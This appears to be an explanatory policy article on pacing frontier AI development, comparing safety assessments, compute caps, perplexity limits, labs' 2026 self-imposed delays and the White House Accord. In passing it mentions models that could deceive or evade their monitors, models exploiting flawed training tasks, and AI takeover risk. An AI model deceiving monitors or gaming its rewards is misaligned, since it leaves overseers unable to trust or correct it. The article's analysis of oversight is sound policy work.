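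Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while facing strong pressure to approve. He expects companies would continue much as before, but with official approval. Assessors might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

Even an honest assessor could make a serious mistake. In the earlier table of safeguards, an assessor who wrongly believed that two safeguards fail independently would approve a level 7 system with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, ten times the accepted limit.

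Even a perfect test of whether a model is safe to deploy would miss some dangers. Thieves could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model that the company never deployed. Companies might also avoid releasing models or testing them on risky tasks, so the public would learn less about what AI can do. And rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now.

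These objections are strongest against a regime that judges only deployments. Amodei's version also covers internal training and use, and adds embedded evaluators and a waiting period. But someone must still be able to judge whether safety has kept up. Westover accepts that a competent body should eventually weigh all the risks together, but until then he prefers simple limits that don't require a mature science of risk assessment.

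### Why fixed limits are easier to verify

An auditor can check how a company used its chips without knowing whether its models are aligned. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. Companies would then have to move compute from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

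In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. After the change, capability research falls to 19%, customers rise to 51%, and research unrelated to capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

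Verification would require the auditors to have access to company records. Companies would have an incentive to label capability research as safety research, and some work is both, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. But whether work counts as safety research is a narrower question than whether a new model could deceive its monitors.

A fixed limit also makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret. If every company may spend 15% on capability research and one spends 40%, the others know it has broken the rule. If the rule allows whatever is safe, a company that speeds ahead might have cheated or might have better safeguards. That ambiguity weakens the threat that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because rivals don't know when to carry it out.

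Westover suggests several other limits of this type. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or might be barred from using any model made after January 2026 for that research. Another option would cap capability compute at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026.

### Why fixed limits become obsolete

A limit on the compute used to train each model becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After two years, a company could stay within the same limit and build a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute.

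This is already a practical problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, uses that same number to define a frontier model. The number made sense as a rough sign of danger when legislators chose it, but it doesn't fall as methods improve.

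A cap on the share of compute used for research can also loosen. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 15% of its supply a year from now will equal 60% of today's supply. That is close to the 64% that the company in Larsen and Dean's example uses for capability research before any cap. A cap at a fixed amount, such as Westover's 10% of spending at the end of 2026, avoids this problem. It also slows the search for better training methods, which needs compute.

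Updating the fixed limit would help, but someone would have to decide each time whether the threshold had moved, which is the question a fixed limit was meant to avoid. Companies would lobby over the answer, and an update can come too late if progress is fast. Choosing between the two kinds of limit partly means choosing how often to make that decision and who should make it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

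In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a mixture of the two. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would change as human abilities grew and people became more confident in the safeguards, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified where the limit should be or how a company would pass.

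OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 1.39 here. Lower values of either mean better prediction.

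A company can't evade a limit on perplexity by pretraining more efficiently, as it could with a limit on compute, because perplexity improves with better pretraining methods as well as with more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Perplexity also lets companies compare progress without publishing their models, although OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

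The measure leaves out what a model learns after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach it skills such as solving problems and writing code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to the proposal by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The table shows his comparison of OpenAI's models, as Faisal reports it. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

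| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss isn't necessarily weak. Companies measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so one number would not mean the same thing for all of them.

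The limit could also make development more dangerous. Companies would have a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learned to exploit flawed tasks in Anthropic's experiments. Drawing on Kaplan's argument, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time before the next limit to look for better training methods.

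Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how quickly such a limit would become obsolete. Among publicly downloadable reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of this group, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the result also applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

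Halving the speed would still be a considerable slowdown. Pachocki also proposed using loss together with other measurements, so the objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan supports sharing the data but prefers combining a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but it would require much of the judgment that a simple measure avoids.

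### What companies held back in 2026

Both companies have recently held back work on their models for safety reasons. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, whereas under common rules, each company would know what its rivals had to do.

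Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company had decided to require better alignment and weight protection than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

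The delay in pretraining may have little effect on the pace of progress. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Other research continues during the six weeks, and it accounts for much of the progress that makes the next model more capable. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, however, that would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

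Those estimates measure only how long the danger takes to arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights and improve its training, the next model's danger threshold could rise even though its capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much the threshold has risen.

The decisions show that companies sometimes enforce conditional limits on themselves even when this causes real delays. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in each case the company chose the standard, judged whether it had met it and could change its mind, so these delays are weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

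### The White House Accord

The most prominent joint commitment so far deals with safeguards and leaves speed alone. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models
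- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- oversight of the results by an independent committee of the board

They also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits might still make the race less dangerous by improving safety work. If they made safety research 25% more productive and the companies in his model kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Faster racing therefore cancels about 26%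 of the benefit, and between 29% and 34% when safety research becomes even more productive.

A law requiring the four layers would not change this argument, because each company could still choose its speed. A pledge by one company to slow down would also achieve little, because its rivals would keep racing.

Gan's conclusion follows partly from his model, in which developers can't change speed and so can't use what an audit reveals to reward a rival's restraint or respond to its cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better information about internal progress can sustain pacing. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from them. An audit would also limit speed directly if a company that failed it had to stop training, which is close to what Amodei wants the government to be able to require.

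Companies may not be free to add a speed limit by themselves. Gan notes that even their meetings on safety standards may raise concerns under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
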